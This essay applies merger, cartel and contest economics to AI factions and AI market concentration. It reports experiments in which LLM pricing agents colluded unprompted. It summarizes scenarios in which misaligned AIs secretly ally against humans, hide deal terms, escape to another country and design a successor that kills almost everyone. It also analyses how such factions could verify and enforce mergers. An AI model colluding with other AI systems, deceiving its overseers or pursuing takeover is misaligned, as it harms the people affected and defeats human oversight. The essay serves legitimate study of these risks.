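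Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with a lead agent and several assistants scoring 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. But such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the amount of text explained most of the variation in performance on a related test. Part of the team's advantage therefore came from doing more work, which makes teams less worthwhile when computing power is scarce.

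These experiments used small teams and models weaker than today's, so they can't establish how a million capable copies would perform. But they are evidence against the idea that copies coordinate without overhead. They also suggest that the best team size would vary by activity, with large teams searching or testing in parallel and small ones handling long chains of dependent decisions. A single faction could still contain all of these teams, just as a large company contains departments of different sizes.

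### Absorbing a rival without a court

Coase's comparison between managing and contracting gives a different result for AI factions than for firms, because factions have no court to enforce their contracts. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that Williamson assumes effective courts. Foss suggests that where the law is weak, promises may be more reliable within a firm than in a market, and we should expect firms to own more of their suppliers. In a comment on Foss's post, Jung-Chin Shen adds that diversified business groups in developing countries are often more profitable than specialized firms.

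On this reasoning, a faction that could not trust its suppliers would want to own them, even if it were somewhat inefficient to do so. Better technology for writing contracts would not change this much, because the hard part would be enforcing them. Factions would therefore have a stronger incentive to absorb others than companies do in a country with reliable courts.

But a faction that took over a rival and left the rival's AI systems running would face all four of Williamson's promises again, because those systems would still have their own goals. It would get the benefits of shared goals only if it changed those systems or replaced them with copies of its own.

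## Mergers and cartels

Rivals can also combine by agreement. Firms do this by merging into one company or by forming a *cartel*, in which they stay separate but agree to produce less or charge more. Both are harder to arrange than the potential monopoly profits would suggest, because a merger can leave the merging firms worse off and each member of a cartel has a reason to cheat.

### The merger paradox

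In a standard model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls until customers buy it all. Suppose all firms have the same unit cost, and choose units so that the price exceeds that cost by 1 − Q when total output is Q. A firm that makes q units earns q(1 − Q). It raises its output until q = 1 − Q, because beyond that point it loses more from the lower price than it gains in sales. If n firms all do this, each makes 1/(n + 1) units and earns

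1/(n + 1)².

*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) points out that some mergers in this model reduce the combined profit of the firms that merge. *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) sets up the simplest case for students, with three firms that each earn a profit of 1/16. If two of them merge and act as one firm, the industry has two equal competitors, which earn 1/9 each. The merging firms' combined profit falls from 1/8 to 1/9, while the third firm's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

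The two firms together made 1/2 before merging, and they gain from the merger only by making less and raising the price. If the third firm kept making 1/4, the merged company could cut its output to 3/8 and earn 0.141, so the merger would be profitable. But the third firm responds to the higher price by expanding to 1/3. The merged company also ends up making only 1/3, and the third firm gets most of the benefit.

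A merger of m firms is profitable only if fewer than √m − 1 firms stay outside it. Four merging firms break even with one outsider, and nine break even with two. The merging firms must therefore make up at least 80 percent of the industry, which is known as the 80 percent rule.

| Firms in the industry | If two merge, change in their profit | Change in each outsider's profit | Smallest merger that pays |
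|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −11% | +78% | 3 firms |
| 5 | −28% | +44% | 5 firms |
| 10 | −40% | +21% | 9 firms |
| 20 | −45% | +10% | 17 firms |

Even a merger of the whole industry is hard to arrange. If three firms merged into a monopoly, they would earn 1/4 in total, or 0.083 each, compared with the 0.0625 each earns separately. But a firm that stayed out while the other two merged would earn 0.111. Each firm would therefore prefer that the other two merge without it, but those two would earn less than if they had stayed separate.

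### When mergers pay

Salant and colleagues assumed that firms can adjust their capital at no cost, so a merged company gains no advantage from owning two firms' factories instead of one firm's. *Mergers under Entry* contrasts this with a 1985 model by Martin Perry and Robert Porter, in which each firm has a fixed amount of capital and more capital lowers the cost of making another unit. A merged firm then has the capital of both, and the merger is profitable if the savings are large enough.

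The cost savings need not be very large for a merger to be profitable. In the three-firm example, suppose the merger lowers the merged company's unit cost by s. The merged company then earns (1 + 2s)²/9, and the outsider earns (1 − s)²/9. The merger is profitable if s is more than about 0.03, but the outsider is worse off than before only if s is more than 0.25. For a product that costs $50 to make and that nobody would buy for more than $150, those thresholds are $3 and $25 per unit, and all three firms gain if the saving is between them.

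The result also depends on how firms compete and on the shape of demand. If firms sell different brands and set prices, rivals respond to a merged firm's higher price by raising their own, so a merger is profitable even without cost savings. Outsiders still gain more than the firms that merge. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a demand curve for which every merger is profitable, even when firms choose quantities and there are no cost savings. The 80 percent rule is therefore a feature of one simple model. The outsiders' advantage holds more generally, and it makes it hard to explain how a series of mergers starts.

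### Cartels

Firms form a cartel to get the profits of a merger without giving up control. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so its members have to enforce the agreement themselves. This makes a cartel the closest business counterpart to an agreement among AI factions.

Suppose n firms sell the same product, charge the monopoly price and divide the monopoly profit π equally. A member that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers and earns almost π until the rest find out. They then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything from then on. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of a dollar due next period. A loyal member's share is worth

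(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)).

A firm does at least as well by staying in the cartel as by defecting if this is at least π, which requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten.

A period here is the time the other firms take to notice a price cut and respond. If firms discount the future by 10 percent a year and take a year to respond, δ is 0.91 and a cartel can have as many as 11 members. If they take three years, δ is 0.75 and it can have only four. Unequal shares make cheating more tempting for the smallest member. A firm with share s of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so a firm with 10 percent needs 0.9 even if it has only one partner.

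A firm that undercuts its cartel partners gains for one period, but an AI faction that breaks a truce by destroying its partner keeps the gain permanently. Suppose two equal factions each get half of everything for as long as they are at peace. If one attacks, it has a probability p of winning everything that remains and otherwise loses everything, and the war destroys a fraction d of the total. With a discount factor of δ, peace is worth ½/(1 − δ) to that faction, and attacking is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The discount factor cancels out, so attacking is better if p(1 − d) is more than ½. A faction with a 70 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything would attack however patient it was.

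Patience gives a faction reason to keep an agreement only if the other party could survive being cheated and retaliate. Factions might still keep agreements about trade or prices, because the victim of a breach could respond.

### Price collusion among language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI systems collude without instructions to do so. Pairs of AI agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The instructions told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI. The agents could not send each other messages.

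In 42 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4, prices typically settled well above the competitive level. When the model's instructions repeated that profit was what mattered, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

One possible reason, based on the agents' notes, is that they wanted to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Those 239 were a tiny fraction of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, so Fish and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They returned to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When they used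 sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by a similar amount.

The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, though the effect faded over several rounds. Under the instructions that produced near-monopoly profits, an agent charged about 10 cents more for each extra dollar its competitor had charged in the previous round, compared with 2 cents under the other instructions. This is consistent with the rewards and punishments that hold a cartel together.

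Earlier pricing algorithms could also reach high prices, but they needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues still found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms used different algorithms. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Researchers are now studying how to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

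Agents may divide a market instead of fixing its price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up splitting the goods between them. A division can be easier to police than an agreed price, because any sale in the other firm's part of the market is a violation. Rival AI factions might similarly divide regions or industries.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that AI systems with conflicting interests can stop competing without an explicit agreement. They are weak evidence that the same systems would refrain from attacking each other, since no agent could put its competitor out of business for good. They also show why counting factions can be misleading. Customers paid nearly monopoly prices in a market with two firms, and several AI factions might likewise treat people much as a single one would.

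### The American merger wave

The largest test of mergers as a route to monopoly took place in the United States between 1895 and 1904. In *The Great Merger Movement*, the historian Naomi Lamoreaux counts more than 150 giant consolidations with dominant shares of their markets, including over 60 in 1899. According to Creanza, more than 2,600 firms took part, and the assets that merged in 1899 were worth 12.5 percent of U.S. gross national product.

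Lamoreaux attributes the wave to a particular sequence of events. Manufacturers had built expensive mass-production plants, and many of their industries grew extremely fast after 1887. A deep depression began in 1893, and firms with costly plants cut prices to keep them running. They tried the usual kinds of collusion, but the price wars were too severe for it to work. When stock prices recovered at the end of the decade, manufacturers used the opportunity to merge whole industries at once, which avoided leaving outsiders to benefit.

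*The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* compares makers of wire nails, who consolidated, with makers of steel rails, who did not. Collusion was harder in industries that had grown quickly, because customers had no settled loyalties and firms didn't yet know how their competitors would respond to a price cut. AI factions would also be new to each other, and one that misjudged a rival's response might start a conflict that neither wanted.

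Most of the giants lost their dominance. Their higher prices attracted new firms almost immediately, and Lamoreaux found that most of the consolidations were less efficient than these newcomers. In the Cournot model, five firms earn 5/36 in total, and merging them all raises this to 9/36. But if one equally efficient firm enters, the merged company's profit falls to 4/36, less than the 5/36 the firms earned before merging. The merger could still be worthwhile, because each year of monopoly makes up for four years of lower profit afterward.

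The consolidations that lasted had some way to keep competitors out. US Steel controlled so much of the country's iron ore that it led the industry for decades, although its dominance eventually left American steelmakers poorly prepared for new technology from abroad. A merged AI faction that controlled the supply of advanced chips would have a similar advantage. Without that control, new rivals might soon replace the ones it had absorbed, as happened with most of the consolidations.

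Lamoreaux also studied New England banks, where mergers were much more profitable for shareholders but still took a long time to arrange. Managers who stood to lose their positions blocked the deals until large savings institutions had bought enough shares to overrule them. An AI system that cared only about its goals, not about its own survival, would have less reason to resist a merger that served those goals.

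### Combining goals

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) describes how AIs might merge more completely than firms do. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep managers and employees working in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid the second problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and assets. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

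If the original AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximizes wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where the AIs choose the weight w by bargaining. The weight may differ from the share of resources each goal receives. Suppose each AI gets the same benefit every time the resources devoted to its goal double, so that utility is the logarithm of resources. A successor with w = 0.6 then spends 60 percent of its resources on the first goal and 40 percent on the second. But if each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, on the same scale, the same successor does best by spending everything on the first goal. AIs of the second kind would have to bargain over resources directly, as in Hoffman's negotiated surrender.

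Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, replying to Hanson's hope that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves and that the same laws would protect human property. Dai argued that merged AIs would not need such laws. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that does not, which would put safer systems at a disadvantage against rivals that could combine.

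The main objection to a merger is that today's AI systems have no explicit utility functions to average. Their goals, so far as they have any, are spread across a neural network. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The objection is strong for current systems but weaker for later ones, since an AI that had learned to give a successor whatever goals it chose could write down a compromise for the successor to pursue, without averaging two networks.

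### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of such a merger. An American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have different goals, and neither has the goals its developers intended. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. A year later, after an arms race, they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which the governments believe will serve both countries. Consensus-1 instead serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

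In a later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI called Agent-4 escapes to China and joins the leading Chinese AI in what the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Copies of both work throughout the same organization, and the arrangement holds because neither can take power alone. The two later agree with an American AI to divide outer space, with 50 percent for the Chinese AI and 25 percent each for Agent-4 and the American AI. All three then design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. This version works more like a government than a merger, because the original AIs continue to exist.

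The scenario's lead writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The final version closely resembled one of the endings of *AI 2027*, and the writer wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. Scenarios are useful here because they specify the steps of such a merger, so critics can ask what each one requires, but they can't establish that the merger would work.

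### Merging without courts

Companies that merge depend on a legal system. Auditors examine the accounts, a contract sets the terms, courts can punish fraud, and public records establish who owns what afterward. AI factions would need substitutes for all of these.

Before rival AI factions could agree on shares, each would have to inspect the other to learn how much it owns and whether it is hiding anything. They could not rely on asking. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no, although agents running on GPT-4 had priced much as a cartel would. Gatlen writes in *AI 2027 Response* that a weaker AI may be unable to tell whether a stronger one is deceiving it. The weaker AI would then demand better terms to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse them.

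They would also need proof that the successor had the goals they agreed on. Dai's proposal helps because neither party has to trust the other's existing design, and both can watch every stage of construction. But the more capable party could still plant a flaw that the other did not notice. Gatlen also expects that extracting one AI's values and giving them to another would be very slow, perhaps so slow that a more capable rival would appear first.

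Gatlen's alternative is a lottery. Suppose a war has a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could agree to delete one at random, with an 80 percent chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20 percent chance that its rival does. Each would double its chances without combining its values with the other's. For AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount, the lottery is worth as much as a merger that divides everything 80–20. But somebody still has to make sure that the loser deletes itself, and Gatlen thinks this may be too hard for any deal to work.

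The third requirement is safety during the handover, when each party has given up some of its strength and could still be betrayed. *AI 2027* proposes replacing both AIs gradually under mutual monitoring. For example, if each AI starts with 50 units of hardware and has transferred 30 percent of it to the successor, an AI that then breaks the agreement has 35 units left and faces 65, because the successor and the other AI both oppose it. Each further transfer leaves a defector weaker relative to its opponents, so the temptation to cheat falls as the handover proceeds.

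The same procedure is riskier if the parties are unequal. If one has 70 units of hardware and the other has 30, and they transfer it at the same rate, the stronger party keeps more than half of the total until it has transferred about 29 percent of its own. It could stop before then and still outmatch everyone else. It would be safer for the stronger party to transfer 20 units before the weaker one transfers anything. This works only if the successor defends the agreement. If the successor secretly favoured the stronger party, everything the weaker one transferred would strengthen its rival.

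The handover could also take a long time. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI hardware and try to keep undeclared hardware below 5 percent of the total. *AI 2027* relies on the successor to find hidden data centers once it runs most of each side's machines. This deters cheating late in the handover but does little to prevent it at the start.

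Dai's original post also considered having existing minds modify themselves to share a goal while a trusted third party verified the change. Dai noted that such mergers might stop with two groups left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party. A jointly built successor avoids the problem in principle, but the last two factions would still have to inspect it without outside help.

### The outsider's position

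In the merger paradox, the firm that stays out gains the most because the merged company cuts its output. When two of three equal firms merge, their combined market share falls from two-thirds to half. A merged AI faction would have no similar reason to leave its machines idle. If two of three equal factions merged, they would have twice the third one's hardware. They could also stop guarding against each other and use the resources they saved against the outsider.

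In a market, the last firm to join a merger can hold out for a larger share, because it would do well on its own. Among armed factions, however, the last one to join might have to accept whatever the others offered, so each would want to be in the first pair. Mergers would therefore be easier to start than in industry, and one could quickly lead to another. The factions in a completed merger also could not be expelled later, as members of an ordinary alliance might be, because they would no longer be separate.

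An outsider that learned of a planned merger would also have reason to attack before the two parties finished it, especially if a handover left their defences in disorder. The merging factions would therefore try to negotiate in secret or merge quickly, and either would make inspection harder. In *AI 2027* the AIs hide the true terms from humans, who are the outsiders in that merger and could have shut it down early.

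The outsider would be safer if defence were much easier than attack. It might then benefit from a merger much as the third firm does, because the two rivals would stop fighting and do less damage to everyone nearby. The merger's cost savings would still threaten it over time. In the three-firm example, the third firm lost profit once the merger had cut unit costs enough, even though nobody attacked it.

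## Concentration in the AI industry so far

The AI industry shows how scale, feedback and imitation affect the number of AI developers when they can't attack one another. Its supply chain is also relevant, because an AI faction would need the same chips and electricity. But AI companies differ from AI factions in that people own and run them, courts enforce their contracts, and one company's model may work for customers with opposing aims.

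### The case for a dominant developer

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable ones tend towards natural monopoly. The same model can plan holidays and find errors in code, so its developer can spread the fixed cost of training over many industries as well as many customers.

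They acknowledged that the computing power behind the models of 2023 was not expensive enough to deter entry for long, but they expected the cost of larger models to be the real barrier. They therefore forecast a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among less advanced models.

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) put more weight on the growth of training costs. Spending on computing power for leading systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If the cost of a leading model triples each year while the market's sales only double, a market that can support ten leading developers today could support four after two years and one after five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

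They also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with a better model than its competitors can use it to develop the next one faster. If further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the laboratory's lead grows. This mechanism doesn't depend on customers, so it would apply to factions as well.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has analysed another advantage of size. Let T be the computing power a developer spends on training a model, and I the computing power it spends on running copies. Twice as many copies do twice as much work. A better-trained model also needs less computing power for the same task. If multiplying T by 10 cuts the running cost by a factor of 10^c, output is proportional to

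I × T^c.

Epoch AI estimates c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling the computing power for both training and running quadruples output, so two equal developers that pooled their machines would double their combined output. If two developers have 60 and 40 percent of the computing power and divide it between training and running in the same way, they produce 69 and 31 percent of the output.

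The gap can also widen over time. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips, with half of all chips used for training and half for making more chips. In this model, a developer that starts with 80 percent as many chips and 80 percent as much training as its rival has only about half as many chips once the rival's stock has grown sixfold, and about a third as many once that stock has grown twentyfold.

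This advantage is limited because developers can trade training for running costs only over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. A large developer might therefore have no advantage in summarizing emails but a considerable one in scientific research, where there is more room for improvement.

### Why competitors can catch up

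*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the research organization RAND, lists five criteria for a natural monopoly: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. Foundation models clearly have economies of scale and scope, and a developer can't recover the cost of training an obsolete model. People mostly disagree about how large training costs are compared with the market, whether users' data creates a network effect, and whether one model is a good substitute for another.

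Goldstein and Salib argue that the costs are small compared with the size of the market. They assume that a leading model costs roughly $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for customers, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. If a second developer trained an equivalent model and the two split the customers, the industry's total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17 percent. The duplication would be wasteful, but revenue could still cover it.

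Goldstein and Salib also argue that imitation is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much better model, V3, and reported that training it had cost just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research.

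Two trends help explain why followers can spend so much less. Korinek and Vipra report that leading developers' spending triples each year, and Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. These rates imply the following costs of staying a fixed time behind the leader.

| Time behind the leader | Training cost as a share of the leader's | Cost if the leader spends $1 billion |
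|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1 billion |
| 6 months | 34% | $340 million |
| 1 year | 11% | $110 million |
| 2 years | 1.3% | $13 million |

These costs would produce the market that Vipra and Korinek forecast, with few leaders and many followers. But a follower that wants to stay one year behind must also triple its budget every year. After three years, the leader would be spending about $30 billion and the follower $3.4 billion, which may still be more than most companies can afford.

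Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case that users' data gives popular models less of an advantage than was once feared. The worry was that a popular model would collect more data, improve and become more popular still. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems and virtual environments, which are scarce, but a developer can build them without having many users. Korinek and Vipra agree that users' data is not the main source of improvement.

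The feedback loop could become stronger again. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) modeled an AI system that improves with users' feedback, which also goes out of date. In their model, several equal developers can coexist if feedback goes out of date quickly enough, but one comes to dominate if developers learn from it faster than it loses value. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI systems may eventually have to learn some jobs, such as an electrician's, by working with people. A company with more systems at work might then learn faster.

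On substitution, Goldstein and Salib point out that people may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each is better at some tasks. They also treat a six-month-old model as a competitor to the newest one. This is reasonable for most customers, who can often do the same work with a slightly older model at a lower price, but less so for rival factions, since a six-month lead in designing weapons or breaking into computers might decide a conflict.

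If Goldstein and Salib are right, trailing developers should match each advance within months, different developers should take the lead over time, and prices should fall. If the feedback loops are strong, one developer should pull further ahead with each generation of models.

### What has happened since 2023

At the end of 2023, the market looked likely to tip. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. Google was second with 7 percent. By November 2024, however, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from the two highest-ranked models, OpenAI's had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. xAI ranked third within 17 months of its founding.

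The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. A quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The OECD also tracks which models offer the highest performance at each price. Eight developers now have at least one such model, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model typically keeps its position for only a few months.

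So far, no developer has moved far ahead of the others, and Goldstein and Salib's predictions have held up well. The forecast of a few leaders with intense competition behind them is also consistent with the record. The feedback loop among laboratories is harder to rule out, because a company may use a better model internally than the one it sells. The OECD warns that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected partners. If they do, public releases would understate the leaders' advantage.

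Despite these figures, the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic". It bases this on the high cost of entry and notes that market share data is hard to obtain. A count of developers is a poor measure of concentration because it gives a tiny company the same weight as the largest. Suppose four of the 47 developers each have 22 percent of sales and the other 43 share the remaining 12 percent equally. The HHI is then about 1,940, roughly the same as for five equal firms and above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

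The eight developers on the frontier do not necessarily have equally capable models, because a cheap model of modest quality can be on the frontier if nothing better is available at that price. Goldstein and Salib count about four companies at the leading edge of capability, which is compatible with the OECD's figure. The market is still an oligopoly even if these few companies compete fiercely and often overtake each other.

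Akimitsu calculated an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of leading models in July 2026, which is the HHI of a market split equally among nearly nine firms. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. The largest developer had 19 percent of usage on OpenRouter. The HHI for the whole market is probably a good deal higher, because customers use OpenRouter partly for the ease of switching, and most of the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week go directly to OpenAI.

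Concentration is much higher when measured by country. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's sample, and American ones released 68. The HHI by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. If each government took control of the developers in its country, dozens of companies could quickly become two main factions.

### Whether the competition will last

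Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market to the early years of internet platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of becoming the one that survived, until most had to give up. They report that many observers thought AI prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, leaving little to pay for training. Some smaller developers were already dropping out. That year Microsoft hired most of the staff of one of them, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI.

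Goldstein and Salib agree that the leading companies lose money, but think this is mainly because they invest so much in research and growth. Either way, the number of competitors depends partly on investors' willingness to keep funding them. The OECD expects higher energy costs and tighter financing to hurt smaller developers more than companies that own their data centers. The number of producers can rise rapidly just before a shakeout, as it did in the American tyre industry.

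Even if competition lasts, it may do little to limit the companies' power. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of a much larger world economy. Each has $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition keeps its profit margin at about 1 percent. These companies would have no market power in the economic sense, because none could raise its prices without losing customers. But they would still be immensely powerful, and a faction that controlled that many machines could use them for something other than serving customers.

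### Models that anyone can download

Many of the newer competitors release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These models make entry much cheaper, because a newcomer can start from a finished model without paying to train one. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu.

Their supply depends on what suits the developers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a developer whose customer builds an application on its model. Greater openness makes the model easier to adapt, but some of what the customer learns from published material also makes it easier to switch to a competitor. Experience with the developer's own model has the opposite effect, since much of it would be useless elsewhere. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong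 this experience effect is:

- If it is weak, the developer can't profitably keep the customer. It opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later.
- If it is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to prevent the customer from switching.
- If it is stronger still, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use and can afford to be more open, because the customer's experience makes leaving costly.

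AI companies sometimes change their policies on releasing model weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. A developer can't recall weights already downloaded, but open-weight models will fall behind closed ones if nobody releases better weights. A faction would have even less reason than a company to publish its best models, since its enemies could use them.

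Open-weight models also make it harder to count potential factions. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. These versions have many owners, but they come from a single family and may have inherited some of the same tendencies. If a parent model had a hidden goal that survived the modifications, many of its descendants might work together as one faction.

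### The inputs behind the models

Akimitsu's figures show that concentration generally increases further up the supply chain, from the models to the materials in the chips that run them.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | about 1,150 | 8.7 | One firm with 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Three firms with 63% |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Three firms with 74% |
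| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | One firm with about 57% |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC with 90% |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML with 100% |
| Gallium, by country | 9,804 | 1.0 | China with 99% |

One company also supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run the models. Akimitsu gives no HHI for this market, but that company's share alone contributes about 7,400 points.

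The figure for cloud computing may understate how concentrated control of AI computing power is. It measures revenue from all kinds of cloud services, and AI data centers require enormous investment. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with forecasts of $660 billion for 2026. Some of these companies also finance the developers that rent their machines. Korinek and Vipra pointed out in 2024 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building its own competing models, so it could have used that position to stifle OpenAI.

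Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave these markets out of their argument and agree that they look more concentrated than the market for models. They note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to challenge Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. But imitation works much less well in manufacturing, which requires equipment such as lithography machines, than in software, where a new developer can download an existing model.

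This makes the supply chain the more important place to look for concentration among factions. There could be hundreds of capable AI systems, but only those with access to enough chips could run many copies or train successors. A faction that lost its supply of new chips could keep using its existing ones, so it would not disappear at once. But Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, after two years the faction's rivals would be training with 16 times as much computing power as it had.

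States already use such chokepoints against each other. China began requiring export licences for gallium, a metal used in chips, in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so China's position does not depend on unusual deposits, and other countries could build refineries. A chokepoint of this kind lasts until others build an alternative, which may take too long for a faction that is already falling behind.

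No single company or country controls every chokepoint in chip production. TSMC can package chips but depends on ASML's machines to print the most advanced ones, and both depend on materials that others refine. A faction that captured one of these steps could stop its rivals from making new chips, but it couldn't make them alone either. Factions that each held a different step could restrain each other until one captured the remaining steps or found a way to make chips without them.

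## When several rivals survive a contest of force

AI companies compete under laws that stop them from attacking one another. If AI factions had no such protection, the number that survived would depend on how reliably a stronger side could destroy or subdue a weaker one. Economists have modelled such contests for decades, and in some models a small advantage grows until one side has everything, while in others the rivals settle into a lasting balance.

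### What a market supplies

A market supplies at least five things that an armed contest lacks:

- Customers set the market shares. A firm gains share by offering buyers something better, and it can't simply seize a competitor's customers.
- The law forbids violence and sabotage, so a firm with twice its rival's revenue can't spend the difference on burning down the rival's factory.
- Courts enforce contracts, which lets a weak firm deal fairly safely with a strong one.
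- Bankruptcy releases a failed company's assets to other producers. The owners lose their investment but remain free to start another company.
- Antitrust authorities can block a merger or break up a dominant firm, as the Department of Justice did with AT&T.

Writers who imagine an economy of competing AI systems often assume, without saying so, that human governments and courts still protect property. If AIs own capital, earn profits and trade peacefully, something must be protecting what they own.

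Removing the institutions can help weak factions as well as strong ones. For example, a weak faction that needs no customers can't go bankrupt. An armed contest therefore lacks some of the ordinary ways for a competitor to disappear, but it allows rivals to eliminate one another by force.

### From effort to outcome

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared two such formulas in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). In the *ratio form*,

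p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)^m,

where C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts, p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, and m is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If one side puts in 120 units of effort and the other 100, the larger force wins with probability 52 percent when m is 0.5, 59 percent when m is 2, and 86 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that luck matters less when m is high. They knew of no attempt to estimate contest success functions from data, although economists routinely estimate the corresponding formulas for production. Any value of m for AI factions is therefore a guess.

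In the *difference form*, only the gap between the two efforts matters:

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))).

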